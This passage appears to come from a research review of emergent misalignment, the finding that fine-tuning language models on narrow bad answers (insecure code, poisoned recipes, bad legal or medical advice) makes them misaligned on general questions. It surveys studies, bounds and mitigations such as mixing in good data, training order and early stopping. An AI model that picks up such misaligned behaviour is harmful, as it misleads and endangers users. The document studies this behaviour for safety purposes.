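The result depends on which bad answers are in the training set, not just on their share or number. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good answers. About 45% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, or 295, produced a slightly higher rate, while 1% produced little misalignment. Depending on which 5% they selected, the rate ranged from 20% to 60%,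 although these training sets were all the same size and contained only bad answers.

### Covering the test questions with good data

Adding general questions with good answers to the mixture gives those questions nonzero probability, so K becomes finite. Kaczér and colleagues added harmless general examples equal to 5% of the bad data. These make up 1/21 of the mixture, so K is 21 if the test questions have the same distribution as the added ones. A mixture risk of 1% then allows a risk of up to 21% on general questions. This is the mirror bound, except that the good data are now the small component.

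The results for Qwen2.5-7B were much better than this weak bound would suggest. Each row comes from a single run.

| Field of the bad answers | Misaligned on general questions, nothing added | Same, 5% added | Misaligned inside the field, nothing added | Same, 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
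| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |

The model behaved far better on general questions but just as badly on questions inside the field, where the added data contained no competing answers. Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, and for security their share on general questions rose from 19% to 26%, so the drop in misaligned answers somewhat overstates the improvement there. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, though for medicine its misalignment on general questions fell only from 35% to 11%. Selecting the added examples worked better than drawing them at random, and the best method favoured answers to which models that were already misaligned assigned a much lower probability than an aligned model did.

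Coverage may also explain why Dubiński and colleagues saw so little misalignment with 90% insecure code, while Wang and colleagues saw some with 75%. Wang and colleagues mixed in secure code, which adds good answers to programming requests but doesn't cover general questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed in chat data, which do cover them. An ideal model of that mixture gives only good answers to ordinary chat, whatever the share of insecure code.

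That protection can fail on prompts unlike the chat data. Dubiński and colleagues asked their models the same general questions but told them to put the answer in a Python template. Neither part of the training mixture contained such prompts. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and with 90% the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. The average rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares and concluded that chance did not explain these reversals.

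In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. The training mixture contained only recipes, so it covered neither question, and the bound can't explain the difference.

Adding chat data doesn't always work this well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing chat data with bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly in some cases and never removed it.

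### Does pretraining count as part of the mixture?

Counting a chat model's pretraining text as part of the training mixture would give general questions some mass, but the guarantee would then allow far less error than has been observed. Suppose the 6,000 bad answers average 200 tokens and the pretraining corpus has ten trillion. The bad answers are then about one token in eight million, and the guarantee for bounded losses would allow an excess error of only about 0.00001 percentage points. Yet after fine-tuning on bad legal advice, Kaczér and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 41% of general questions.

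One problem is that pretraining text includes bad advice and villains' dialogue as well as good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens these characters because they make those answers more likely.

Even with a perfectly clean corpus, the bound would not be useful, because fine-tuning doesn't minimise the combined risk. Each update reduces the loss on the fine-tuning data alone, and the earlier data affect only the starting point. Including the shortfall in the optimisation error γ, as in the first section, doesn't help. If fine-tuning raises the error on the clean data by 25 percentage points, γ is itself about 25 points, so the bound only limits the increase to about its actual size.

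Fine-tuning on bad answers in one domain can also lower a model's score in another, as an example with two parameters shows. The model scores a on general questions and a + b on medical ones, where +1 is good and −1 is bad. Pretraining leaves a = 1 and b = 0. A developer then fine-tunes the model on bad medical answers by gradient descent on squared error. The gradient is the same for both parameters, so they fall equally, to a = 0 and b = −1, which brings the medical score to −1. The general score has dropped from 1 to 0, although the fine-tuning data contained no general questions.

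The values a = 1 and b = −2 would have fitted both tasks perfectly, but the fine-tuning loss does not favour them. If the fine-tuning data include any good general answers, training eventually reaches those values, though it takes longer when the share of such answers is smaller. The general score then recovers fully while the medical score stays at −1, much as in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment.

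### The order of training

The order of the training data can matter more than the proportion of bad examples. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure code examples and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to the test prompts were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead brought the rate down to 0.5%. Bad answers made up about 98% of the fine-tuning data in these runs, yet the model gave misaligned answers less often than one trained on a random mixture with 75% bad code.

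Later training on good data does not fully repair the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good chat examples, but the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated good and bad training phases for a 14-billion-parameter model. Misalignment jumped soon after each switch to bad data, even when good data had already realigned the model.

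The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that models learn the fine-tuning task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. The early and late versions of each model trained on the same mixture, so a bound that depends only on ρ is the same for both.
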